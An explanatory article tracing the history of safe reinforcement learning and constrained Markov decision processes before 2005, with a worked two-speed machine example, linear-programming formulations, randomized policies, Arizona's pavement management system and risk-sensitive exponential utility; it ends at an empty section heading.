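# Safe reinforcement learning and constrained Markov decision processes before 2005

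## Markov decision processes, learning and the kinds of safety guarantee

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts on a system, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where it is also important to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during learning, deployment or both.

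Most of the methods used in safe reinforcement learning are older than the name. Operations researchers, who plan stock levels and maintenance, for example, usually took a full probabilistic model as given and computed the best plan under it. Control engineers also began from a model, typically of a physical system, but often had goals other than finding an optimum. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list holding a system near an operating point, following a set path and keeping the state within a range as common goals. Machine-learning researchers tended to drop the model and let the program learn by acting. These communities occasionally met, as at *Safe Learning Agents*, a spring 2002 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where the programme included Perkins and Barto's method and papers on driver assistance and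 on safe learning in monkeys. Safe reinforcement learning became a single organised field only later. The usual marker is García and Fernández's survey of August 2015, in which they noted "the lack of an established taxonomy" and supplied one. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe a literature that grew from tens of publications to over a thousand within a few years.

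### A machine with two speeds

Nearly all of this work uses the same model, the Markov decision process (MDP). One example is a factory machine that an operator can run slow or fast, and that is cool, hot or broken at each step. The table gives the reward for each choice, in units of output, and the state that follows.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | Slow | 1 | Cool |
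| Cool | Fast | 2 | Hot |
| Hot | Slow | 1 | Cool |
| Hot | Fast | 2 | Hot (probability 0.98) or broken (0.02) |
| Broken | Either | 0 | Broken |

That is a complete MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so a machine that has been hot for an hour is no more likely to break at the next step than one that has just heated up. If this isn't true of the real machine, the modeller has to include the time spent hot in the state.

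A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Running the machine under a policy produces rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their discounted total, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore say $\gamma$ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of surviving another step, or as just a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Because the machine breaks at random, the return varies from run to run. The usual aim is to maximise its average, the expected return.

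The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, reduces this long-run problem to a one-step comparison. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest expected return obtainable from state $s$. Then

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big).$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, under the best available action. This gives one equation per state, and a computer can solve the equations together by starting from any guess and repeatedly recomputing the values from the current ones until they converge. Choosing the best action in each state, according to these values, is an optimal policy.

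With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a machine that starts cool, always running slow has an expected return of 10, running fast when cool and slow when hot gives about 15.3, and always running fast gives about 17.3. Always running fast is therefore optimal by the standard criterion, although it eventually breaks the machine with probability one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, running fast only when cool has an expected return of about 150, compared with about 68 for always running fast. The optimal policy changes near $\gamma = 0.945$, so whether it breaks the machine depends on a discount factor that the designer may have chosen for mathematical convenience.

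### Learning without the table

Solving the Bellman equation requires the table. A reinforcement learner starts without it and has two options: estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from experience and then plan with the estimates, or skip the model and learn the worth of each action directly. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the best-known method of the second, model-free kind. It keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Each time the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$, it works out a target $y$, which is what that single step suggests the action is worth:

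$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b),$$

where $b$ runs over the actions available in $s'$. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\, y.$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap between the two to close.

The learner can detect the two per cent risk only through breakdowns. Suppose its estimates for the machine at $\gamma = 0.9$ are already right, with fast running while hot worth 16.95 and slow running worth 16.53. A fast step that the machine survives raises the estimate for fast running slightly. A fast step that breaks the machine is worth only 2, since no further reward follows, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate drops to about 15.5, below the estimate for slow running.

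Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability one. The proof requires bounded rewards, estimates stored in a table, and learning rates that, for every state and action, have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often, which is the condition that matters for safety. Watkins and Dayan add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. Their proof allows the experience to come in disconnected pieces, so a technician may replace the machine after each breakdown. But if the machine breaks down once every fifty attempts on average, infinitely many attempts would require an unlimited supply of machines.

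This is the exploration problem. A learner that always takes the action with the best current estimate may never discover that another is better, so it must sometimes try actions whose results it does not know. The common methods of exploration do not take harm into account. One picks a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Another, Boltzmann exploration, makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where a higher "temperature" $\tau$ means more experiment. A third treats untried actions as excellent until experience shows otherwise. García and Fernández object to this third method especially, because the unknown parts of a system are often the dangerous ones. The random methods do damage even after learning has mostly finished. An operator who has settled on the careful policy, but still chooses at random one step in ten, will run fast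 in five per cent of hot steps and break a machine about once in every thousand hot steps.

Kaelbling and colleagues object to gathering data first and planning afterwards, partly because random exploration "might be dangerous". They also recommend judging a learner by its regret, the reward it loses by having to learn instead of acting optimally from the start. Regret usefully counts mistakes whenever they occur, but it measures them only in reward, so wrecking a machine counts for no more than the lost output unless the reward includes a penalty for the damage.

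### Where safety can enter

One way to discourage breakage is to change the objective by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the machine breaks. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal policy runs the machine carefully once the penalty exceeds about 13 units of output. With a penalty of 12, it still runs the machine until it breaks. The penalty sets a trade-off between output and breakage, and the designer has to work out afterwards what behaviour it produces. Other changes to the objective penalise the spread of the return or replace its average with its worst possible value.

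With a separate constraint, the designer leaves the reward unchanged, gives each breakdown a cost of 1, and requires the expected discounted cost to stay below, say, 0.05. Always running fast has an expected discounted cost of about 0.15 from a cool start, so the constraint rules it out but still allows some fast running while hot. An MDP with such constraints is called a constrained MDP. The designer no longer has to decide how much output a breakdown is worth, only what level of breakdowns is tolerable, which is often easier for an engineer or regulator to judge.

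The crudest method is to restrict the set of actions. If the controller cannot select "fast" while the machine is hot, the machine never breaks, whatever else the learner does, but the expected return falls by about 12 per cent. Q-learning works well here because deleting an action leaves a smaller MDP to which the convergence theorem still applies. The learner will find the best of the remaining policies and can explore freely among the remaining actions.

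García and Fernández divide the field a little differently, into two main branches. The first changes the optimisation criterion, covering worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria that balance return against risk, constrained criteria, and others borrowed mostly from finance. The worst case can be the unluckiest run of a known system or the least favourable of several possible models. The second branch changes the exploration process, either with outside knowledge (an initial policy, recorded demonstrations, a teacher who gives advice) or with a measure of risk that steers the learner's choices. García and Fernández admit that the branches overlap, since a new criterion also changes how the learner explores, and a constraint arguably leaves the criterion as it was. The survey is also written from a machine learning perspective, and its overview table lists no constrained method earlier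 than 2006, decades after operations researchers had begun to solve such problems.

All of these approaches need information that the reward signal does not contain. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), a review of applications, states that changing the objective and limiting the permitted solutions both require domain knowledge or extra data analysis. García and Fernández go further, arguing that no learner can entirely avoid harm in a high-risk setting without outside knowledge, because it would have to visit a bad state before it could label it as bad.

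### Kinds of guarantee

Two methods can both be "safe" and offer very different things. The weakest guarantee in common use holds in expectation. For a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

This constrains an average over runs and guarantees little about any single run. An average of 0.1 unsafe steps per run may mean one unsafe step in every tenth run or ten unsafe steps in every hundredth. Discounting makes the average harder to interpret. Under the always-fast policy, breakdown is eventually certain, yet the expected discounted breakdown cost is only 0.15. That figure is a probability of breakdown only if $\gamma$ is taken to mean that each step has a one in ten chance of being the last, regardless of breakdown.

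A guarantee with a stated probability limits the share of runs in which anything goes wrong at all:

$$\Pr\big(s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t \le H\big) \le \delta,$$

where $H$ is the length of the run. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the operator can afford two fast steps while the machine is hot (a risk of 3.96 per cent) but not a third (5.88 per cent). The two kinds are related. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven forms of constraint and show that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, without discounting. A limit on the expected number is therefore a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability, and a popular one, since the probability is hard to handle directly. With discounting the substitute can fall short. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement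 Learning* (2026) bounds the shortfall, for a suitably chosen cost, by a quantity of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, with $T$ the time horizon. It disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but even then the two formulations are not equivalent: a policy can meet the limit on probability and fail the limit on expected cost.

Guarantees that hold with probability one, or in every possible run, are stronger still. Perkins and Barto write their safety properties in both versions, "with probability 1" and "for certain". The two are equivalent for avoiding a state in a finite MDP, because if some run reaches the broken state, it does so after finitely many steps, and that has positive probability. They differ for claims about reaching a state. Suppose slow running cooled a hot machine only half the time. A hot machine left on slow would then cool down with probability one, but a run in which it stayed hot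 forever would still be possible, and no fixed number of steps would guarantee that it had cooled.

Brunke and colleagues, who write for robotics, classify constraints as hard (satisfied at every step), probabilistic, or soft (the method only encourages compliance). They count limits on expected total cost as soft, along with penalties. Operations research treats such a limit in a constrained MDP as a strict condition on the plan. Both descriptions are accurate, because the plan's expected total cost must stay within the limit but individual runs can exceed it.

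Guarantees also differ in whether they cover only the final policy, after learning has converged, or every step along the way. Watkins and Dayan's theorem holds with probability one, but it concerns the estimates in the limit, not what happens to the machines during learning. According to Perkins and Barto, most reinforcement learning algorithms of their day offered no guarantee on the quality of control during learning. García and Fernández find that most methods which change the criterion are meant to produce a safe final policy, with little regard for safety during learning. That is reasonable if the learning happens in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. The pattern persists in the recent algorithms compared by Wachi and colleagues, where those that limit a cumulative cost are usually designed for safety after convergence, while those that limit the cost at each step are typically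 designed for safety throughout training.

The possible guarantees also depend on how much of the model is known. A planner with the full table can check a policy before running it, while a learner with no table can check nothing in advance. For a partly known system, Brunke and colleagues write the model as a known component plus an unknown one that the learner estimates from data. Engineers might know how fast the machine heats up but have only a range for its chance of breaking. Stronger guarantees tend to require more knowledge. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) finds that hard constraints need accurate models and lead to some over-caution. For example, the ban on fast running while hot protects the machine in every possible run, during learning and after, but only if the table is right. If slow running also breaks a hot machine once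 in a thousand steps, an operator who keeps returning to the hot state will eventually break it without violating the ban.

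## 1960 to 1983: constrained decision problems solved by linear programming

The Bellman equation does not naturally accommodate a limit on a second quantity, such as a requirement that the expected discounted number of breakdowns stay below 0.05. Under this limit, whether a hot machine may run fast depends on how much of the allowance the policy uses at other times, which a single value per state does not record. Around 1960, several operations researchers reformulated the problem, taking as unknowns the share of time that the system spends in each state under each action. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so the search for a policy becomes a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. George Dantzig's simplex method could already solve linear programs on the computers of the day.

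### From Manne to Derman

Several researchers formulated sequential decision problems as linear programs at almost the same time. Manne (1959), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, a discussion paper of the Cowles Foundation at Yale, defined an unknown $x_{ij}$ as the joint probability that the system is in state $i$ and the manager takes decision $j$. The journal version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (Manne, April 1960), worked through a stock-control problem and suggested that the method might prove an efficient alternative to Bellman's. Manne optimised a long-run average. According to Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, d'Epenoux introduced the discounted version in 1960, and De Ghellinck published another average-reward version in the same year. D'Epenoux wrote in French, but an English paper, *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory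 Problem*, followed in 1963 and combined linear programming with Ronald Howard's dynamic programming.

It is hard to establish who first formulated these problems as linear programs. Wolfe and Dantzig, in *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain* (1959), credit Manne, d'Epenoux and R. M. Oliver. But their report is dated November 1959 and cites a conference talk of April 1960, so the surviving text must have been written later than its date. Historical summaries also differ on what the first papers did. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in *The Linear Programming Approach*, write that these papers rephrased the optimality equations as a linear program and did not start from the share of time spent in each state and action. That does not fit Manne, whose unknowns were joint probabilities of state and action from the beginning.

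At first, the linear programming formulation produced only policies that Bellman's method could also find. Wolfe and Dantzig proved that some optimal solution uses only one option in each state, and *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note printed right after Manne's article, contains another proof. So when reward is the only concern, some deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state) is optimal.

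Cyrus Derman of Columbia University extended linear programming to control problems with constraints. Derman (1962) had shown that linear programming finds the optimal rules for several kinds of control problem. Derman (1963), *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, considered equipment that wears out and whose condition an inspector classifies at regular intervals. The aim is to maximize the expected time between replacements, subject to bounds on the probability that a replacement comes about through certain undesirable states. This is a constrained MDP, although the paper does not use that term. If the undesirable state is a breakdown that forces a replacement, each item breaks down at most once, so the expected number of breakdowns per item equals the probability of a breakdown.

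*Probability Bounds in Replacement Policies for Markov Systems*, from about 1970, considers an operator who knows only that a failure costs orders of magnitude more than a replacement. That is too vague to define a cost objective but enough to justify a limit on the probability of failure. A sensitivity analysis then gives the range of failure costs for which ordinary cost minimisation would lead to the same policy, and the paper concludes that the two approaches appear essentially equivalent. This conclusion depends on a special feature of the problem, its deterministic solution, and does not hold for the machine with two speeds.

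Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, made the general case for linear programming because it can handle large numbers of side constraints, which are difficult for dynamic programming. Kallenberg regards the seventh chapter of Derman's 1970 book, *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*, as the starting point for the study of constrained MDPs. This is fair for the general theory, though Derman had been solving particular cases since 1963.

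### The discounted program, step by step

The discounted version is the easiest to derive, and *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter of lecture notes, gives the derivation in full. Let $p_0(s)$ be the probability that a run starts in state $s$. For a given policy, define

$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

This is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Together they form the policy's occupation measure, which is all one needs to know about the policy to compute its expected return, $\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ divided by $1-\gamma$.

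Not every set of shares is possible. A machine cannot spend half its time hot if it never runs fast. The flow-balance equations express this, with one equation for each state $s$:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\sum_{a} T(s',a,s)\,x(s',a).$$

The left side is the time spent in $s$. On the right are the two ways of getting there, by starting in $s$ or by arriving from some state $s'$. For the hot state of the machine at $\gamma = 0.9$, which always starts cool, the equation reads

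$$x(\text{hot, slow}) + x(\text{hot, fast}) = 0.9\,\big[x(\text{cool, fast}) + 0.98\,x(\text{hot, fast})\big].$$

A limit $d$ on an expected discounted cost adds one more line, and the whole program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \text{flow balance in every state},\\
& \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d,\\
& x(s,a)\ge 0 .
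\end{aligned}$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ in the cost limit is easy to omit, as *Linear Programming Methods* does. At $\gamma = 0.9$, omitting it would make the limit ten times too high.

The solution is a list of shares, and an operator needs a policy. To recover one, divide each share by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}.$$

It is not obvious that a machine run in this way will really produce the shares in the solution. To check, write $x(s)$ for the total share of state $s$ and replace $x(s,a)$ by $\pi(a\mid s)\,x(s)$ in the flow-balance equations. They become

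$$x(s) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} x(s')\,P_\pi(s',s),$$

where $P_\pi(s',s)$ is the probability of moving from $s'$ to $s$ under $\pi$. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, these equations have exactly one solution. The true shares of $\pi$ satisfy them too, so the two must agree. If the total for some state is zero, the division fails, but the policy never visits that state and any action will do there.

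Applying the division to the shares of any policy, even one that depends on the whole past, gives a policy with the same shares that depends only on the present state. *Linear programming formulation*, a set of lecture notes updated in 2026, states this result for all policies. Under a discounted criterion, memory therefore never improves the expected return or lowers the expected cost.

For the machine, give each fast step in the hot state a cost of 0.02, its chance of causing a breakdown, and set the limit at 0.05. The program has this solution:

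| State and action | Share of discounted time |
|---|---|
| Cool, fast | 0.387 |
| Hot, fast | 0.250 |
| Hot, slow | 0.318 |
| Broken | 0.045 |

The cost is $0.02 \times 0.25 = 0.005$, which is exactly $(1-\gamma)\,d$. Dividing 0.250 by the hot state's total of 0.568 gives 0.44, so the policy is to run the machine fast whenever it is cool and in 44 per cent of steps when it is hot. The expected return is about 15.9, compared with 15.3 for the careful policy.

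No penalty on breakdowns makes this policy the only optimum. As the penalty rises past about 13 units of output per breakdown, the optimum switches from always running fast to the careful policy. At exactly that penalty, which is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit, both policies and every blend of them are optimal, so the designer still has to choose the blend by some other means.

### Why limits call for random choice

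A smaller example shows where the randomness comes from. A machine has only one state. Running it fast earns 10 per step and has a cost of 1, running it slow earns 4 and costs nothing, and the average cost may be at most 0.25. With a single state, flow balance requires only that the two shares add up to 1, and the program is

$$\text{maximise } 10\,x_{\text{fast}} + 4\,x_{\text{slow}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{\text{fast}} + x_{\text{slow}} = 1,\quad x_{\text{fast}} \le 0.25,$$

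with both shares non-negative. Each extra bit of fast running adds reward, so the optimum uses the whole allowance. The machine runs fast a quarter of the time and earns $0.25\times 10 + 0.75\times 4 = 5.5$ per step. There are only two deterministic policies. Always running fast breaks the limit, and always running slow earns 4 and leaves the allowance unused.

In the general case, the possible occupation measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Without a cost limit, a linear objective always has a best point at a corner, which is why Wolfe and Dantzig needed only one option per state. A cost limit cuts off part of the polytope. The best remaining point usually lies on the cut, partway along an edge between two of the original corners, and represents a policy that sometimes takes one action and sometimes another.

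The number of rows in the linear program limits how much randomness an optimal policy needs. If a linear program with $m$ rows has an optimal solution, it has one with at most $m$ positive unknowns. Flow balance gives one row per state, and each state that the policy visits needs at least one positive unknown. Each cost limit adds a row, which allows one more positive unknown. So with $K$ limits, an optimal policy needs at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic one. The machine has three states and one limit, and its solution has four positive shares.

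Keith Ross proved the corresponding result for long-run averages in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989). He showed that a problem with $K$ limits never requires randomising in more than $K$ states. The proof assumes a finite, unichain problem, meaning that under every deterministic policy the system settles into a single set of states, which it then keeps revisiting. Vivek Borkar extended the result to infinitely many states that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, in *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994), and Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz proved a discounted counterpart in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996). These bounds do not grow with the number of states, so a plant with ten thousand states and one limit needs a random choice in at most one state.

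In *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, Kolesar (1967) studied ageing equipment with a bound on the probability that it fails in service. He found that a "randomized control limit rule" is optimal. Under this rule, the operator keeps the item while its wear is below a certain level, replaces it above that level, and chooses at random between the two only at that level.

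Some engineers dislike randomized controllers, and with one limit on a long-run average they can avoid them. The operator of the one-state machine could repeatedly run it slow for three steps and fast for the fourth, with an average cost of exactly 0.25. Ross showed that a round-robin policy of this general type is optimal for a single constraint, although the controller must keep track of its place in the cycle. Some limits do not require randomization at all. In the replacement problem with unknown failure costs, the bound on hazard applies separately to each decision to keep the system running, so the optimal policy is deterministic.

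### What a limit in expectation permits

The one-state machine has another optimal policy, which makes a single random choice at the start. With probability 0.25 it runs the machine fast for ever, and otherwise it runs it slow for ever. The expected average cost is still 0.25 and the expected reward is still 5.5. But a quarter of the runs have an average cost of 1, four times the limit, and the rest have no cost at all. If the operator instead makes a fresh random choice at every step, the long-run average cost is 0.25 in practically every run, by the law of large numbers. Both policies have the same occupation measure, so they correspond to the same solution of the linear program.

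The difference matters if the cost is a dose of radiation to whoever works beside the machine. In 1989, Ross and Ravi Varadarajan proposed a stricter condition in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*. It requires the time-average cost to stay below the limit with probability one, which rules out the single coin toss. In the one-state example, the stricter condition does not reduce the reward, since randomising at each step still earns 5.5. But if the first choice of speed is permanent, a limit in expectation still allows the single coin toss, which earns 5.5, while the condition on individual runs allows only slow running, which earns 4.

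The stricter condition can also lead to simpler policies. Ross and Varadarajan note that when the long-run average cost is limited only in expectation, there may be no optimal or even nearly optimal stationary policy, meaning one that uses the same rule at every step. They proved that with the limit on individual runs, nearly optimal stationary policies exist if the limit is achievable and every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Their later paper, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), removed the reachability condition. Because the limit applies only to the average over an infinite run, a run can satisfy it and still have very high costs early on.

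Choosing a policy once at the start can be safer than randomizing at every step. In the example of the machine that can break, running about 33 per cent of machines always fast and the rest carefully gives an expected return of 15.9 and an expected discounted breakdown cost of 0.05. Running every machine fast in 44 per cent of the steps when it is hot gives the same values. However, every machine eventually breaks under this step-by-step policy, while only the 33 per cent that always run fast ever break under the mixture. The discounted cost does not reflect this difference.

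Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, study mixtures of this kind for total undiscounted costs, in a model where a run can end in a final state that adds no further cost. They prove that with $J$ limits on non-negative costs, and under mild conditions, a mixture of at most $J+1$ deterministic stationary policies is optimal. With one limit, a single weighted coin toss between two such policies is enough. The result covers continuous states and actions, such as temperatures and speeds, as well as labels such as "hot" and "fast".

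Feinberg and Uriel Rothblum had already proved this for models in which the run ends under every policy and the probability of a very long run shrinks uniformly over all policies. Discounted problems belong to that class if $\gamma$ is interpreted as the probability of surviving another step. Piunovskiy and Zhang also allow policies under which the run may never end, but their assumptions must make such policies suboptimal. For safety, the undiscounted total is often more natural. If a failure has a cost of 1 and can happen only once per job, the expected total is the probability that the job ends in failure, much as in Derman's 1963 replacement problem.

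### Systems that can settle in different places

The discounted program works for every finite MDP. Long-run averages are harder to handle because an early move can decide where the system spends the rest of time. Derman showed in his 1970 book that a unichain problem with cost limits has an optimal stationary policy whenever the limits are achievable, and that a linear program finds it. In a multichain problem, there is at least one policy under which the system may settle in any of two or more separate sets of states. Derman remarked that nobody had published a satisfactory treatment of the program in shares of time for this case, even without cost limits. Kallenberg, who became Arie Hordijk's first doctoral student at Leiden in 1976, recalls that he and Hordijk took their research topic from this remark.

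Eric Denardo and Bennett Fox had proposed a suitable program in 1968. It has a second set of unknowns, $y(s,a)$, alongside the shares $x(s,a)$. The $x$ describe where the system spends its time in the long run, and the $y$ account for how it gets there from its starting state. Without the $y$, a solution could assign all the time to the most profitable region even if some runs could not reach it. Extracting a policy from Denardo and Fox's program was complicated and took a second linear program. Hordijk and Kallenberg showed in 1979 that an optimal deterministic policy can be read directly from a corner solution. In each state, the policy takes an action with positive $x$ if there is one, and otherwise an action with positive $y$.

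Kallenberg added the cost limits in a 1980 thesis, its 1983 published version and a joint 1984 paper. These works showed that the extended program has the same optimum as the original constrained problem over all possible policies. However, the policy that achieves this optimum may have to change with time, and one of Kallenberg's examples shows why. State 2 gives a reward of 1 per step and cannot be left. State 3 gives no reward, and a run there can stay or move to state 2. From state 1, a run must go immediately to state 2 or state 3. Of all runs, 1/4 start in state 1, 3/16 in state 2 and 9/16 in state 3. The expected long-run share of time in state 2 may be at most 1/2.

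The best policy sends every run from state 1 to state 2. At the first step only, it also moves one ninth of the runs that start in state 3 to state 2, which brings the share in state 2 to exactly one half. No stationary policy can do this. If it leaves state 3 with any positive probability, every run there eventually leaves and the share rises to 1. If it never leaves state 3, the share is at most seven sixteenths. The optimal policy is in effect the single coin toss from the one-state machine, because half the runs end up in state 2 permanently, at twice the limit, and the other half never enter it.

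Kallenberg does not recommend the general procedure for practical use because it begins by listing every deterministic policy, and a problem with twenty states and two actions in each has more than a million. The 1983 book therefore also gives conditions under which the simple division of shares yields an optimal stationary policy. Discounted problems with limits always have an optimal stationary policy, which is a good reason for an engineer to prefer them if the discount factor is justified.

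### Arizona's roads

The best-documented early application was a set of models for planning road repairs, which involved no learning. The Arizona Department of Transportation decided to build them in the mid-1970s. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983), the project had the support of top management and a steering committee, a consultant largely completed the models by 1979, and the department first used the optimisation model in 1980. The consultant was Woodward-Clyde, whose final report is Kulkarni, Golabi and colleagues (1980), *Development of a Network Optimization System*.

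Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982), in *A Statewide Pavement Management System*, describe a system that produced maintenance policies for each mile of a 7,400-mile network, based on a Markov model of how pavement wears and how repairs improve it. They report that the system saved $14 million in its first year, fiscal 1980–81, almost a third of the state's budget for preserving its roads, and they forecast savings of $101 million over the next four years. These figures come from people involved in building the system, as Kulkarni and Golabi had worked on the consultant's report and Way was at the department. The size of the savings also depends on what the department would otherwise have spent.

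Arizona's linear program made cost the objective and road condition the limit, reversing the usual roles of money and safety in the examples above. It minimised the total cost of keeping the network at "specified standards", as Kelvin Wang and John Zaniewski explain in *20/30 Hindsight*, a 1996 article on the system's successor. A standard such as "no more than 5 per cent of the network in poor condition" (an invented figure) fits the program easily because it limits the sum of the shares $x(s,a)$ over the poor states.

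The standards were policy choices rather than results of the model, and the optimisation would have followed a badly chosen standard as exactly as a good one. Golabi and colleagues write that the model combines management policy decisions and budgetary policies with environmental factors and engineering decisions. Officials could still adjust a standard once they knew its price. The Federal Highway Administration, writing about such state programmes in general, considers it invaluable to be able to tell a legislature what each level of service would cost.

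This mathematics also suits a road network better than a single dangerous machine. With thousands of miles of road, an engineer can read $x(s,a)$ as the fraction of the network that is in condition $s$ and receives treatment $a$. If a randomised policy prescribes resurfacing with probability 0.4 for a given condition, crews can resurface 40 per cent of the miles in that condition instead of choosing at random for each mile. A limit in expectation is also reasonable, because the actual share of poor road in a large network should stay close to its expected value unless a hard winter damages many miles at once. But the limit applies only to the network as a whole, so it offers little to someone who lives beside a mile that the plan leaves in poor condition.

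The department used its probabilistic tools for more than two decades. In *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System*, Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet (2006) write that these tools had been adequate for the original requirements, but that the department now wanted to plan routine maintenance with the same software. It bought a replacement from Stantec, the firm that wrote the report. The new system models deterioration with curves fitted to past road data. The department still sets separate limits on road condition for each type of route.

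## 1972 to 1989: objectives that penalise risk

From 1972 onwards, operations researchers studied objectives that account for how much the return varies from run to run, using either an exponential function of the return or its variance. A limit on an expected cost does not control this variation. At $\gamma = 0.9$, always running the two-speed machine fast has an expected return of about 17.3, but a run with an early breakdown may return less than 4. The careful policy, which runs the machine fast when it is cool and slow when it is hot, returns 15.3 every time.

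### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, proposed maximising the certain equivalent of the return, meaning the sure amount that a decision-maker would accept in its place. For a return $R$ and a fixed number $\beta$, it is

$$U_\beta(R) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big].$$

Negative $\beta$ makes the criterion risk-averse, positive $\beta$ makes it risk-seeking, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the criterion becomes the expected return. Writers who minimise costs reverse the sign. García and Fernández use both conventions, since risk aversion corresponds to positive $\beta$ in their general definition but to negative $\beta$ in their exponential formula.

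For small $\beta$, the criterion is approximately the mean plus a multiple of the variance. To see this, expand the exponential:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] = 1 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[R] + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[R^2] + \dots$$

Then use $\log(1+u) = u - u^2/2 + \dots$, keep the terms up to $\beta^2$, and divide by $\beta$:

$$U_\beta(R) \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2\big) = \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R).$$

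Suppose the choice is between a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 12. The gamble has a mean of 6 and a variance of 36.

| $\beta$ | Certain equivalent of the gamble | Mean plus $\beta/2$ times variance | Better choice by the exact criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 5.64 | 5.64 | Gamble |
| −0.2 | 3.03 | 2.40 | Sure 5 |
| −1 | 0.69 | −12 | Sure 5 |

The preference changes near $\beta = -0.057$, so a designer can choose $\beta$ by deciding which gambles of this kind are acceptable. The number depends on the units, so measuring output in pence instead of pounds would require dividing $\beta$ by 100. In the last row, the approximation fails badly, giving a value below the worst possible outcome. The exact criterion always stays between the worst and best outcomes and approaches the worst as $\beta$ approaches $-\infty$.

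The exponential suits sequential problems because it turns sums into products. Suppose there is no discounting and the run has a fixed length. For negative $\beta$, let $W_t(s)$ be the lowest achievable expectation of $e^{\beta G}$, where $G$ is the reward still to come from state $s$ at time $t$. Then

$$W_t(s) = \min_a\, e^{\beta R(s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,W_{t+1}(s').$$

This is a Bellman equation with multiplication in place of addition. It takes a minimum because dividing by a negative $\beta$ reverses the order. The controller doesn't need to track past rewards, since they multiply the value of every option by the same factor.

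Howard and Matheson used policy iteration to maximise the certain equivalent gained per step in runs that never end. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving its action in each state. Their example was a taxi driver who works in three towns and has 18 possible policies, of which only five are ever optimal as $\beta$ varies from 1 to −1. The certain equivalent per trip falls from 13.34 for a risk-neutral driver to 8.48 at $\beta = -1$. The proof requires that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes a machine that stays broken.

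### Why the best policy can change with time

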